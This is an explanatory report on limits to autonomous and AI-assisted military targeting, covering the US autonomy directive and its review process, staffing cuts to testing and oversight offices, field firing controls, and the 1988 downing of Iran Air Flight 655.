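# Limits on autonomous military targeting, and how its hidden errors are found

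## What is an autonomous targeting system, and what counts as a limit beyond its design?

An autonomous targeting system is a military system in which software does some or all of the work of finding, choosing and attacking targets. Armed forces have used computerised decision aids since the 1970s, and the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which finds and shoots at incoming missiles by itself, entered service in 1980. Machine learning, in which developers train software on examples instead of writing out every rule, has since let software recognise more kinds of things. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun cite reported uses of artificial intelligence (AI) decision aids by Israel in Gaza and in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The spread of these systems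 raises the practical question of who can stop a wrongful strike, and the harder question of whether anyone would learn that it was wrongful.

"Autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition, as Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, want writers to name the exact type of system they mean, because an objection to one type may not apply to another. They are right, and this precision matters most when distinguishing a weapon from software that only advises.

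### Weapons, and software that advises

Under the 2023 US directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version said "human operator" and that the new one drops "human". The change makes little difference, since the directive defines an operator as a person.

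In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, describes how an autonomous weapon works. A person switches it on, its sensors measure things like heat, shape or speed, and it strikes when the readings match a general "target profile". The user therefore does not choose which particular object the weapon will hit, or exactly when. This does not require AI, and a landmine qualifies under the ICRC's definition. Phalanx, a more sophisticated system, searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks for a kill without operator input during the engagement, according to the international lawyer Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

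A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, works this way in its manual mode. It detects and tracks an aircraft or missile, and a crew member decides whether to fire.

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets, or supplies information about them, but it applies no force itself and leaves the decision to attack to a person. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for example, runs image-recognition software over drone video and satellite pictures and marks the objects it detects for human analysts. Israel's Habsora ("the Gospel") reportedly goes further and recommends targets after comparing phone, image and location data.

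In practice, one system can fall into more than one of these categories. The Patriot's crew, for example, can switch it to an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages the selected target without the crew's involvement. The radar and missiles are the same in both modes. As Blanchard and Bruun say, a system's type can depend more on its configuration and orders than on its hardware.

Lack of time can have much the same effect on decision-support software. Suppose a program proposes 180 targets an hour to one officer, who must clear the queue and so has twenty seconds for each. If a proper check of the intelligence takes ten minutes, the officer can read the program's summary and agree with it or not, but cannot find out whether it is true. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes the officer even more likely to approve. Blanchard and Bruun call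 software in this position a "de facto" autonomous weapon, because the person who formally decides has become a passive approver.

Some analysts would redraw the definitions for this reason. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats the whole software-run chain from detection to attack as a weapon system. Sari keeps the older distinction, arguing that at least one human decision always separates a support system's output from physical force. This distinction is useful for legal purposes because anyone can apply it. However, it reveals very little about how much the person making that decision contributes, which determines whether a bad proposal becomes a strike.

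### From sensor data to damage assessment

In military doctrine, choosing a target is a long process of narrowing down options. The table below simplifies the version Sari draws from NATO doctrine and adds the uses of software reported by Sari and by Blanchard and Bruun.

| Stage | What software does | Where a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Detects and classifies objects in video, satellite images and other data | Analysts choose what to search for and can discard a detection |
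| Development | Cross-references sources, for instance to match a phone number with an address | Analysts judge how far to trust each source |
| Validation | Looks for further data that support the nomination | Reviewers decide whether the target is lawful, and can place it on the no-strike list, the register of protected places that forces may not attack |
| Approval | Ranks targets, suggests munitions, helps to estimate damage to the surroundings | A commander approves, alters or refuses the attack |
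| Strike | Tracks the target; in an autonomous weapon, also matches sensor readings to a profile and fires | Operators confirm that the object in view is the approved target, and can abort if the weapon allows it |
| Damage assessment | Supplies material for reports on what the strike hit | Analysts check the result and can report suspected civilian deaths |

Sari finds software in use at every stage, but no existing system that automates the entire selection. An autonomous weapon works only at the strike stage, on a category of target that people chose beforehand. Its users cannot look at the particular object before the attack, so they must exercise most of their control earlier, when they decide where and for how long to switch it on.

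When a target appears unexpectedly and demands an immediate response, NATO forces use a compressed version of the sequence called dynamic targeting, with the same criteria but less formality and often less detail. The sequence itself also has a weakness, because a commander at the approval stage sees the candidates that earlier software brought forward, described with the information it kept. The commander can refuse a proposal, but may have no way of noticing what the software filtered out.

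### Limits inside and outside the design

A design limit is something the system cannot do, whatever its users want. For example, a weapon whose only sensor responds to radar signals cannot home in on a person on foot. An external limit comes from outside the system's programming, and people can tighten it, relax it or ignore it without changing the code.

Some limits are partly built into the design and partly set from outside it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, US policy calls for a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and otherwise to break off or get further input from the operator. The ability to break off is part of the design, but the boundary that a commander enters before a particular mission is an external limit, even though software enforces it.

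External limits come in five kinds:

1. Approval before fielding. Officials can refuse to let the armed forces build or use a system. For certain autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), senior Pentagon officials must agree before formal development and again before fielding.
2. Operating limits. A commander sets the area, the time, the types of target and the firing mode for a mission. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against things like missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present.
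3. Human approval of each target. Nobody may attack until a named person has agreed to that attack.
4. Outside law or contract. A treaty, a court or a supplier forbids a use that the armed force would have allowed itself. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected changes to its Pentagon contract that removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts.
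5. Review after the strike. Investigators work out what happened, for example through a civilian harm assessment, a military's own inquiry into whether a strike killed or injured civilians.

Each of the five limits binds only if it can stop or change a strike that the system would otherwise make, for example by delaying it, requiring a smaller bomb or moving the aim point.

Some policy language fails this test on its own. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase limits nothing until someone turns it into a setting, a veto or a refusal to buy. Human approval of each target passes only if the approver has the time, the information and the authority to say no, and the officer with twenty seconds has only the authority. Review after a strike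 comes too late for the people affected, so it can only limit later strikes, and only if its findings lead someone to correct a list or withdraw a system.

Evidence on whether a limit constrains targeting decisions is hard to interpret. A commander who has never refused a target may approve whatever is proposed, or planners may know what the commander would refuse and no longer propose it. A count of approved strikes cannot distinguish these cases, but records of rejected nominations, aborted attacks and altered plans can help.

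### What the law asks of an attacker

Many external limits rest on three principles of international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm.

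Experts disagree about how autonomous weapons strain the duty to verify targets. The ICRC holds that users must satisfy themselves at activation that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time in its mission, would be lawful. Sari replies that the duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can complete verification at activation, because the weapon has not yet found its target. Sari splits the duty into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the person or object about to be hit is the one the information describes. An autonomous weapon may do part of this work after activation. The ICRC's position leads towards tight restrictions on where and against what such weapons may operate, while Sari's draws attention to how well the weapon does its part of the verification.

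Both accept that complying with the law does not guarantee a correct result. Feasible precautions are those that are practically possible in the circumstances, and states differ on how much doubt they tolerate. Sari contrasts Norway's manual, under which a target must be more likely than not to be lawful, with the much stricter "reasonable certainty" that France and Spain require. Norway's threshold alone would allow a force to make 100 attacks, each with a well-founded 60% confidence that the target is lawful, even though the force should expect about 40 of them to hit something unlawful to attack.

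### Moral errors, and how they stay out of sight

Legality is therefore too narrow a measure of whether a strike went wrong. A moral error is a use of force that harms people the attacker should have spared, whether or not it broke the law. Most moral errors in targeting take one of three forms.

Wrong identification means that the attacker takes a civilian or civilian object for a military target. Blanchard and Bruun describe software that nominates people because their daily patterns resemble those of existing suspects. A taxi driver who regularly carries fighters, without knowing who they are, could produce such a pattern. In an autonomous weapon, such a mistake leads directly to an attack unless something intervenes, whereas with a decision-support system a person must first believe the output and act on it.

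Stale data can lead a system to attack something that was once correctly identified as a target but no longer is one. Britain's military manual, which Sari cites, gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the unit moves elsewhere. The software may identify the building correctly and still direct a bomb at something that is no longer a military objective. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, therefore, inclusion on an approved target list is not enough, and forces must keep reassessing the target until the attack.

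An attacker can misjudge civilian harm even when the target is genuine and the data about it are current. The error is about who else is nearby or what the weapon will do to them. Support software contributes to this error when it gives wrong information about where civilians are.

Any of these errors can stay hidden, either undetected or concealed. An error is undetected if nobody in the responsible force has recognised it, and concealed if somebody in the force knows of or suspects it and keeps it from those who should be told. An undetected error can become a concealed one, for instance when an analyst replays the video of a strike a week later, sees a child and closes the file without reporting it. Better sensors and more thorough checks may expose undetected errors, but they do much less against concealment, because somebody already has the information and is withholding it.

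Identifying either kind requires establishing what was really at the target (the ground truth) independently of the system that chose it. If assessors consult the same database that listed a house as a weapons store, they will record its destruction as a success. Witnesses, hospital records and visits to the site can supply a separate account, but a force may be unwilling to rely on local sources. *DTM-26-001*, a Department of War memorandum of June 2026, bars Pentagon offices from publicly citing as authoritative any casualty figures from organisations that the US designates as terrorist, from government bodies under their control, or from sources that rely on their figures. Its wording leaves investigators free to follow up such figures as leads.

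A force's own records can differ greatly from what is on the ground, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that software scans 1,000 buildings, of which 40 hold weapons and 960 are homes. It flags 36 of the weapons stores and 48 of the homes. Each flagged home is a false positive, a harmless object that the software labels as a target. The software has sorted 948 of the 1,000 buildings correctly, or nearly 95%, yet 48 of the 84 buildings on its list, or 57%, are homes. Because homes outnumber weapons stores by 24 to one, even a 5% error rate among homes produces more false positives than correct detections.

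Officers now review the list. They approve all 36 weapons stores and catch half of the false positives, so the force strikes 60 buildings, 24 of them homes. Human approval meets the test of a binding limit because it stopped 24 wrongful strikes, but 40% of the strikes that went ahead were still wrong. The force later acknowledges 6 of the 24 errors. In 3 other cases an analyst recognises the mistake and tells nobody, and in the remaining 15 no one in the force ever realises. The force's records therefore list 6 errors in 60 strikes, a rate of 10% instead of the true 40%.

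## What must an autonomous weapon pass before the US military fields it?

Before the US military can field an autonomous weapon, the weapon must satisfy the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the current version of a directive first issued in 2012. Every weapon the directive covers must go through testing and a legal review. Some also need a senior review, in which three top Pentagon officials must approve the weapon before development and three must approve it before fielding. The directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it. As Human Rights Watch points out, the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

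The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not to mines, unguided or manually guided munitions, unarmed vehicles or cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, the official who handled the 2023 revision, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already govern cyber weapons.

It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which on the usual reading include decision-support software such as Project Maven. A program that ranks houses for bombing therefore needs no senior review, however much it influences which targets are chosen.

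### Which weapons need the senior review

An autonomous weapon needs the review unless its intended use falls into one of four exempt classes:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously, such as a missile that homes in on the one ship an operator chose.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack. They may fire only at objects. Phalanx fits this description when it guards a crewed warship.
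3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations, again by firing only at objects.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for instance by jamming a drone's radio.

"Operator-supervised" means a person can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive does not forbid a sentry gun that picks human targets by itself, but such a gun would need the full review, even on the perimeter of a base, because the defensive exemptions cover only attacks on objects.

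The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is harder to enforce. The "specific target group" an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon can be one particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class of target, such as every tank of a certain model. Tan describes a case that the wording leaves open. A brigade sends a drone swarm after a tank formation scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and by the time the swarm arrives the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, they may still be pursuing the group the operator selected, or they may be choosing targets for themselves, in which case the swarm is an autonomous weapon and should have gone through the review.

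As with the Patriot, a weapon's classification can also depend on how people use it. Anduril, an American arms company, makes Altius drones that can recognise and track targets, and Tan says they could carry out a whole mission alone. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack each target. A drone that works this way can count as semi-autonomous, but commanders may not later use or modify it as an autonomous weapon without the approvals that the directive requires.

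The armed services and defence agencies themselves submit weapons for review. A working group of Pentagon staff advises them on whether a weapon needs review, but only when they ask. A service that wrongly classed its weapon as semi-autonomous might therefore never trigger the review. Officials must document any decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding, which would let an auditor find the mistake later. Human Rights Watch has asked the Pentagon to clarify who is responsible for deciding that a weapon needs review.

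### Two approvals

The first approval comes before "formal development", which begins only after a preliminary design exists, so early prototypes don't need it. The second comes before fielding, which means any operational use, even of a prototype. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding. At each stage, three officials must all approve.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
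|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations of the controls, training and doctrine show that they can exercise it |
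| Time and area | The weapon will finish within the intended limits, or else stop or ask an operator | No separate item |
| Bystanders | The design and plan of use account for risks to "non-targets" | No separate item |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy interference | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Monitoring | No separate item | Staff watch for changes in surroundings, data and use that could cause failures |
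| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The second stage addresses harm to bystanders by requiring compliance with the law of war and by requiring tests to reflect how serious an "unintended engagement" would be. The directive defines that term as force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Human Rights Watch feared that this wording, new in 2023, would overlook civilians harmed by an attack on something else. That fear seems overstated, because the definition also includes collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

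The more serious gap is that the definition measures error against what the commander meant to hit. If a commander orders an attack on a clinic that an old file lists as a barracks, and the weapon destroys it, the strike would not count as a weapon error in a review. The senior review is therefore much less likely to catch bad intelligence than a weapon that strays from its orders.

The directive gives no numerical pass mark either. It calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, which is weaker than the 2012 version's "ensure", and defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". Suppose a drone makes 300 test attacks and never hits a wrong object. A drone with a true error rate of 1% would get through 300 independent attacks without a mistake about 5% of the time (0.99^300 is roughly 0.05). At the usual 95% confidence, the clean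 record therefore rules out only error rates above about 1%. A force that launched 2,000 such drones could still make 20 wrongful attacks, and more if the battlefield were more confusing than the test range. Three officials would have to decide whether that risk was acceptable.

Approval covers the weapon only as the officials reviewed it. If its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to take it outside the original approval, it needs a new review before development and another before fielding. Smaller software changes need testing but not new approval from the officials. When engineers update the software often, whoever decides which changes are small has a lot of control over when the weapon is reviewed again.

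### Human judgment without approval of each attack

Many people take the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" to mean that a person must approve every attack. The Pentagon has encouraged that reading. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026) quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

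The directive does not require a person to approve every attack. If it did, no weapon would meet its definition of autonomous, and there would be no autonomous weapons to review.

A person can exercise the judgment earlier, when setting the operating limits. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack air-defence radars and limits it to an empty stretch of coast for two hours. Nobody approves the specific radar it hits, but the commander has already judged that anything emitting an air-defence radar signal there during those two hours will be a lawful target. That judgment would be much harder to defend over a city full of civilian transmitters, where the commander might need an operator to confirm each target.

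According to Tan, the phrase has no formal definition, and US diplomats said in 2016 that it was vague on purpose because the right level of judgment depends on the setting. This is a fair reason not to write one rule for both a ship's defensive gun and a drone that searches for targets over land. But without a definition, outsiders have no fixed standard for showing that a given attack involved too little judgment. If the rule required individual approval, an investigator could check compliance by looking for the approver's name in the log.

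### Waivers, and the duty to report them

The directive lets the Pentagon skip the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who would otherwise have to sign at one or both stages, may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for a waiver.

A waiver removes the two approvals and the list of things officials must verify. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply, so a waived weapon should not reach troops untested. But the waiver removes the chance for someone outside the programme to look at the results and refuse the weapon.

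The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the directive's requirements. The law does not let legislators veto a waiver. They can ask questions, hold hearings or withhold money later, but the weapon may already be in use by then. The public may still not learn of the waiver, particularly if the weapon is classified.

### Has the review ever stopped a weapon?

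Human Rights Watch collected the few statements officials had made about the review's first decade. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The Congressional Research Service also knew of none that had gone through it, and said this was because the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. In January 2023 an official told campaigners that the department was "constantly having conversations" about which weapons the directive covers, but would not comment on individual systems.

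No refusal is publicly known. Nor is there any known case of reviewers demanding a change to a weapon, or of a waiver.

Officials had nothing to judge in the early years, so the absence of reviews does not show that they were lenient. Perhaps the exempt classes covered everything the United States was building. Engineers may also have kept an operator's decision in their designs to avoid the review, in which case the policy restrained weapons without a recorded refusal. Tan's interpretation is that the United States does not currently authorise deploying offensive, fully autonomous weapons. No report contradicts this, but the Pentagon has not said so directly.

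On paper, the review is a binding limit, because any one of the signatories can stop a weapon. No one outside the government knows whether it has ever worked that way. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 requires regular reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which should give the missing numbers to at least the committees that receive them.

The 2023 revision may have made approval easier to get. Klare (2023) thought the new text was meant to help bring autonomous weapons into the arsenal by clarifying the review. Horowitz, quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023), said the aim was a common understanding of what the directive says. The document grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart, which experts who spoke to Breaking Defense expected to help developers.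 Both accounts can be true, because a clear procedure saves developers time even if the officials who make the decision are strict. Without published decisions, outsiders cannot tell how strict those officials are.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The 2023 directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and directs national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires testing, and AI systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It uses "controllability" to mean the ability to monitor and correct a system. It neither abolishes the senior review nor orders the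 Pentagon to keep it, and it does not require a person to approve each attack.

The deadline was 3 September 2026. As of early December, no new version is publicly known, though the Pentagon could have issued one without publishing it. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some legislators should learn of a new version even if the public does not.

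A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that 90 days might be too short to study how the changes would affect American forces (Gallego, 2026). He argued that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and the deaths of civilians in countries that host US troops. The United States could lose the use of bases or airspace after such an incident, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by fooling a hastily fielded weapon.

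Senator Gallego asked Hegseth six questions. One was whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon unit working on these weapons, has any staff dedicated to preventing and responding to civilian harm. Another was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support software, which the existing directive does not cover. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, and NOTUS reported that none had come by mid-June.

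Horowitz, now outside government, is less worried, and told NOTUS that the military will put reliability first in the weapons it deploys and that Congress could write the central role of human judgment into law. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would do some of this. The military's own interest is a reasonable safeguard against weapons that crash, miss or hit friendly troops, because the users find out and want them fixed. It is a weaker safeguard for civilians whom a weapon mistakes for fighters, because if the force records those deaths as successes, its commanders will think the weapon is reliable.

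### The case for speed

The Pentagon argues that waiting is dangerous too. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes Hegseth as saying in a November 2025 speech, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". That means accepting a greater chance of buying a flawed weapon so that troops spend less time without a useful one.

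Defence against drones is the clearest example. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force rejecting "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". A follow-up memo is meant to reform the long approval process for weapons that shoot drones down (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

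Extra checks can lead to deaths if they delay a weapon that would save lives. Suppose that drones kill two soldiers a month at a base, and that a new interceptor would prevent half of those deaths. Six more soldiers would die during a six-month delay, so the delay is justified only if the extra checking saves more than six lives. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months.

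But this kind of interceptor is already mostly exempt from the senior review. If it defends a base, fires only at drones and has an operator who can stop it, the three signatures don't delay it. Reforming purchasing would help those soldiers without changing the review.

The weapons that do need the review include those that would search for targets in enemy territory. There, speed mainly benefits American troops, while much of the risk of error falls on civilians who have no say in whether to accept it. NSPM-11 partly addresses this by stating that AI can make operations more precise and so reduce harm to civilians. If that is true of a particular weapon, delaying it could also lead to civilian deaths. The Pentagon would find out whether it is true through realistic testing. The memorandum does not estimate how many lives have been lost because of slow approval.

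### Who does the checking

The officials who sign depend on evidence that other people gather, and two of the offices responsible for that evidence are short of staff.

The first is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which issues guidance on testing AI in weapons and leads "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The directive tells reviewers to verify that an AI-equipped weapon is consistent with the programme's strategy, but the Pentagon has not finished building the programme. *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, 2026), an October audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found problems with collaboration and staffing. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that only 3 of the programme's 10 authorised posts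 were filled in February 2026, and that 29 of its 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April.

The council that coordinates the programme did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, reports that officials from four parts of the department had problems during that time that they thought collaboration would have eased. The office told the auditors that it was unlikely to fill its vacancies while reorganising. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing problem.

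GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Three of the projects involved counter-camouflage or target recognition (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). For four of the ten, respondents said no project requirements matched the programme's principles, and three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). Ten selected cases cannot represent the 378 AI uses the Pentagon counted in February, but they show that a project can start without the safeguards the policy assumes.

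The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's place in the department also raises a question of independence. The office reported to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons for development. Under the January 2026 AI strategy, the whole department must speed up its use of AI. The strategy also calls for models free of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use, an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

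The cuts went deeper at the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Under the directive, it oversees test standards for autonomous weapons and judges whether the programmes on its oversight list have met them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), 106 of those posts were filled at the time, and Hegseth called some of the office's functions redundant and said they slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Defense News reports that staffing had recovered to 45 by September 2025. The reorganisation also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies.

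GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, according to Defense News and a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before the cuts, but a starting figure of 265 fits better with the roughly 90 programmes that all three sources say came off the list. Some of those programmes had finished testing or been cancelled, so the drop overstates the loss of scrutiny. More worryingly, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects in a fast-track purchasing route that skips some of the usual steps, and its staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid tests that the law requires.

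GAO concluded that weapons are now more likely to reach troops with undocumented flaws, though it did not identify a weapon in which this had happened. Such a case would also be harder to find with fewer testers. Congress had ordered the testing office to report on how the cuts affected its work, but as of May 2026 the office had not done so. In August, the Pentagon also ended its public reports on weapons testing, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

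## How do commanders limit a system once it is in use?

Commanders limit a weapon in the field through orders to its crew and through the weapon's settings. Tan points out that some weapons can already run fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them in semi-autonomous use. Changing a setting takes seconds, even where policy forbids it.

### Modes, orders and boundaries

The firing mode determines whether a person or the system starts an attack. A person starts it in a manual or semi-automatic mode, while in an automatic mode the system does so unless someone stops it.

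Air-defence commanders also give their crews one of three weapon control orders:

- Weapons free: crews may fire at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight: crews may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile.
- Weapons hold: crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.

If an aircraft doesn't answer when a battery asks it to identify itself, the crew may shoot it down under weapons free. Under weapons tight, the crew needs more evidence than silence, because a friendly aircraft with a broken radio wouldn't answer either. But all three orders have a large exception, which is that units may still defend themselves. The crews that shot down Iran Air 655 and a British Tornado, two of the worst air-defence mistakes on record, both thought they were under attack.

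Commanders can also restrict the area, the time and the types of target. For example, they might allow a battery to fire automatically only at ballistic missiles, only during a missile alert, and never into a corridor that friendly aircraft use. A restriction on target type works only as well as the system can tell types apart, because a battery limited to missiles can fire at any track whose speed, height and path the software classifies as a missile's.

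Finally, someone can abort the attack. This is easy before launch and often impossible a few seconds later.

The table shows how these controls work in three American systems.

| System | What people set | What the machine does alone | How people stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a ship's last-ditch gun | The mode and the profile of a threat | In automatic mode, everything from search to firing | A "hold fire" setting |
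| Aegis, the combat system of US cruisers and destroyers | Rules for handling tracks, and whether the crew or the computer starts an attack | Tracks many aircraft at once and shares the data with other ships; can also fire if the crew has set it to | Withhold the firing command, or override automatic fire |
| Patriot, a land-based missile battery | The mode, the criteria for each type of threat, and the codes for recognising friends | Classifies each track and guides the missile; in automatic mode, also launches it | Decline to launch, or override automatic fire |

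One setting can override another. On the morning the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, one of its two Phalanx guns was out of order. The other was in automatic anti-aircraft mode, but "hold fire" was on. An investigator who knew only the mode would have wrongly thought the gun was free to shoot.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the U.S. cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The timeline below comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Times are in Iranian local time, and distances are in nautical miles.

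| Time | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | New track 47 miles away | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles | An operator reports a military transponder code, and the crew labels the aircraft an F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | The ship tells its headquarters it will fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
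| 10:22 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles | Captain Will Rogers holds fire, having no sign of a fighter's radar |
| 10:23 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles, then 12,000 at 14 | An operator reports that the aircraft is descending; Rogers decides to fire |
| 10:24 | 12,950 feet at launch, 13,500 at impact | Several operators remember a height of about 7,800 feet |

Aegis measured the aircraft's height correctly throughout. The crew even broadcast the height in the ship's radio warnings to the aircraft, giving it as 7,000, then 9,000, then 10,000 feet. The first missile arrived about 20 seconds after Rogers turned the firing key, which left almost no time to reconsider.

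The first of the crew's two main mistakes concerned the transponder, a device that answers a radio query with a code. Flight 655 was sending an ordinary civilian code, but an operator briefly saw a military one that US intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The operator had to move the query range by hand to follow the airliner, and the military code probably appeared because the equipment was still querying the area around the airport and picked up another aircraft there.

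The second mistake was a report that the aircraft was descending. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking the screen directly in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. A psychiatrist and a physiologist whom Fogarty called in suggested "scenario fulfillment" as the explanation, in which people who are sure an attack is coming reject data that don't fit.

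Most of the error was therefore human, but the equipment made it harder to catch. The large displays Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time, so he depended on what people told him. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from his ship's computers.

The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. At least one of them took it for a civilian flight, and the captain judged it harmless. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* cited this as evidence that the information was available. That inference is fair, although the Sides was not in a gunfight and the airliner was not flying straight at it.

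The senior reviewers disagreed about how much the mistaken report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft could have attacked from its true height. He thought Rogers had to treat the aircraft like an F-14 for as long as it might be hostile. If Crowe was right, accurate altitude reports alone might not have saved the airliner.

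The Navy's first reports were wrong. The Vincennes reported shooting down an F-14, and about half an hour after the shot its headquarters reported a confirmed kill. By early evening the headquarters knew that Flight 655 was overdue in Dubai, yet the ship still reported later that the aircraft had been descending at 7,800 feet. Crowe told the public that the aircraft had been diving, that it was flying at more than 500 miles an hour, and that it was outside its usual air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these three claims with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all of them.

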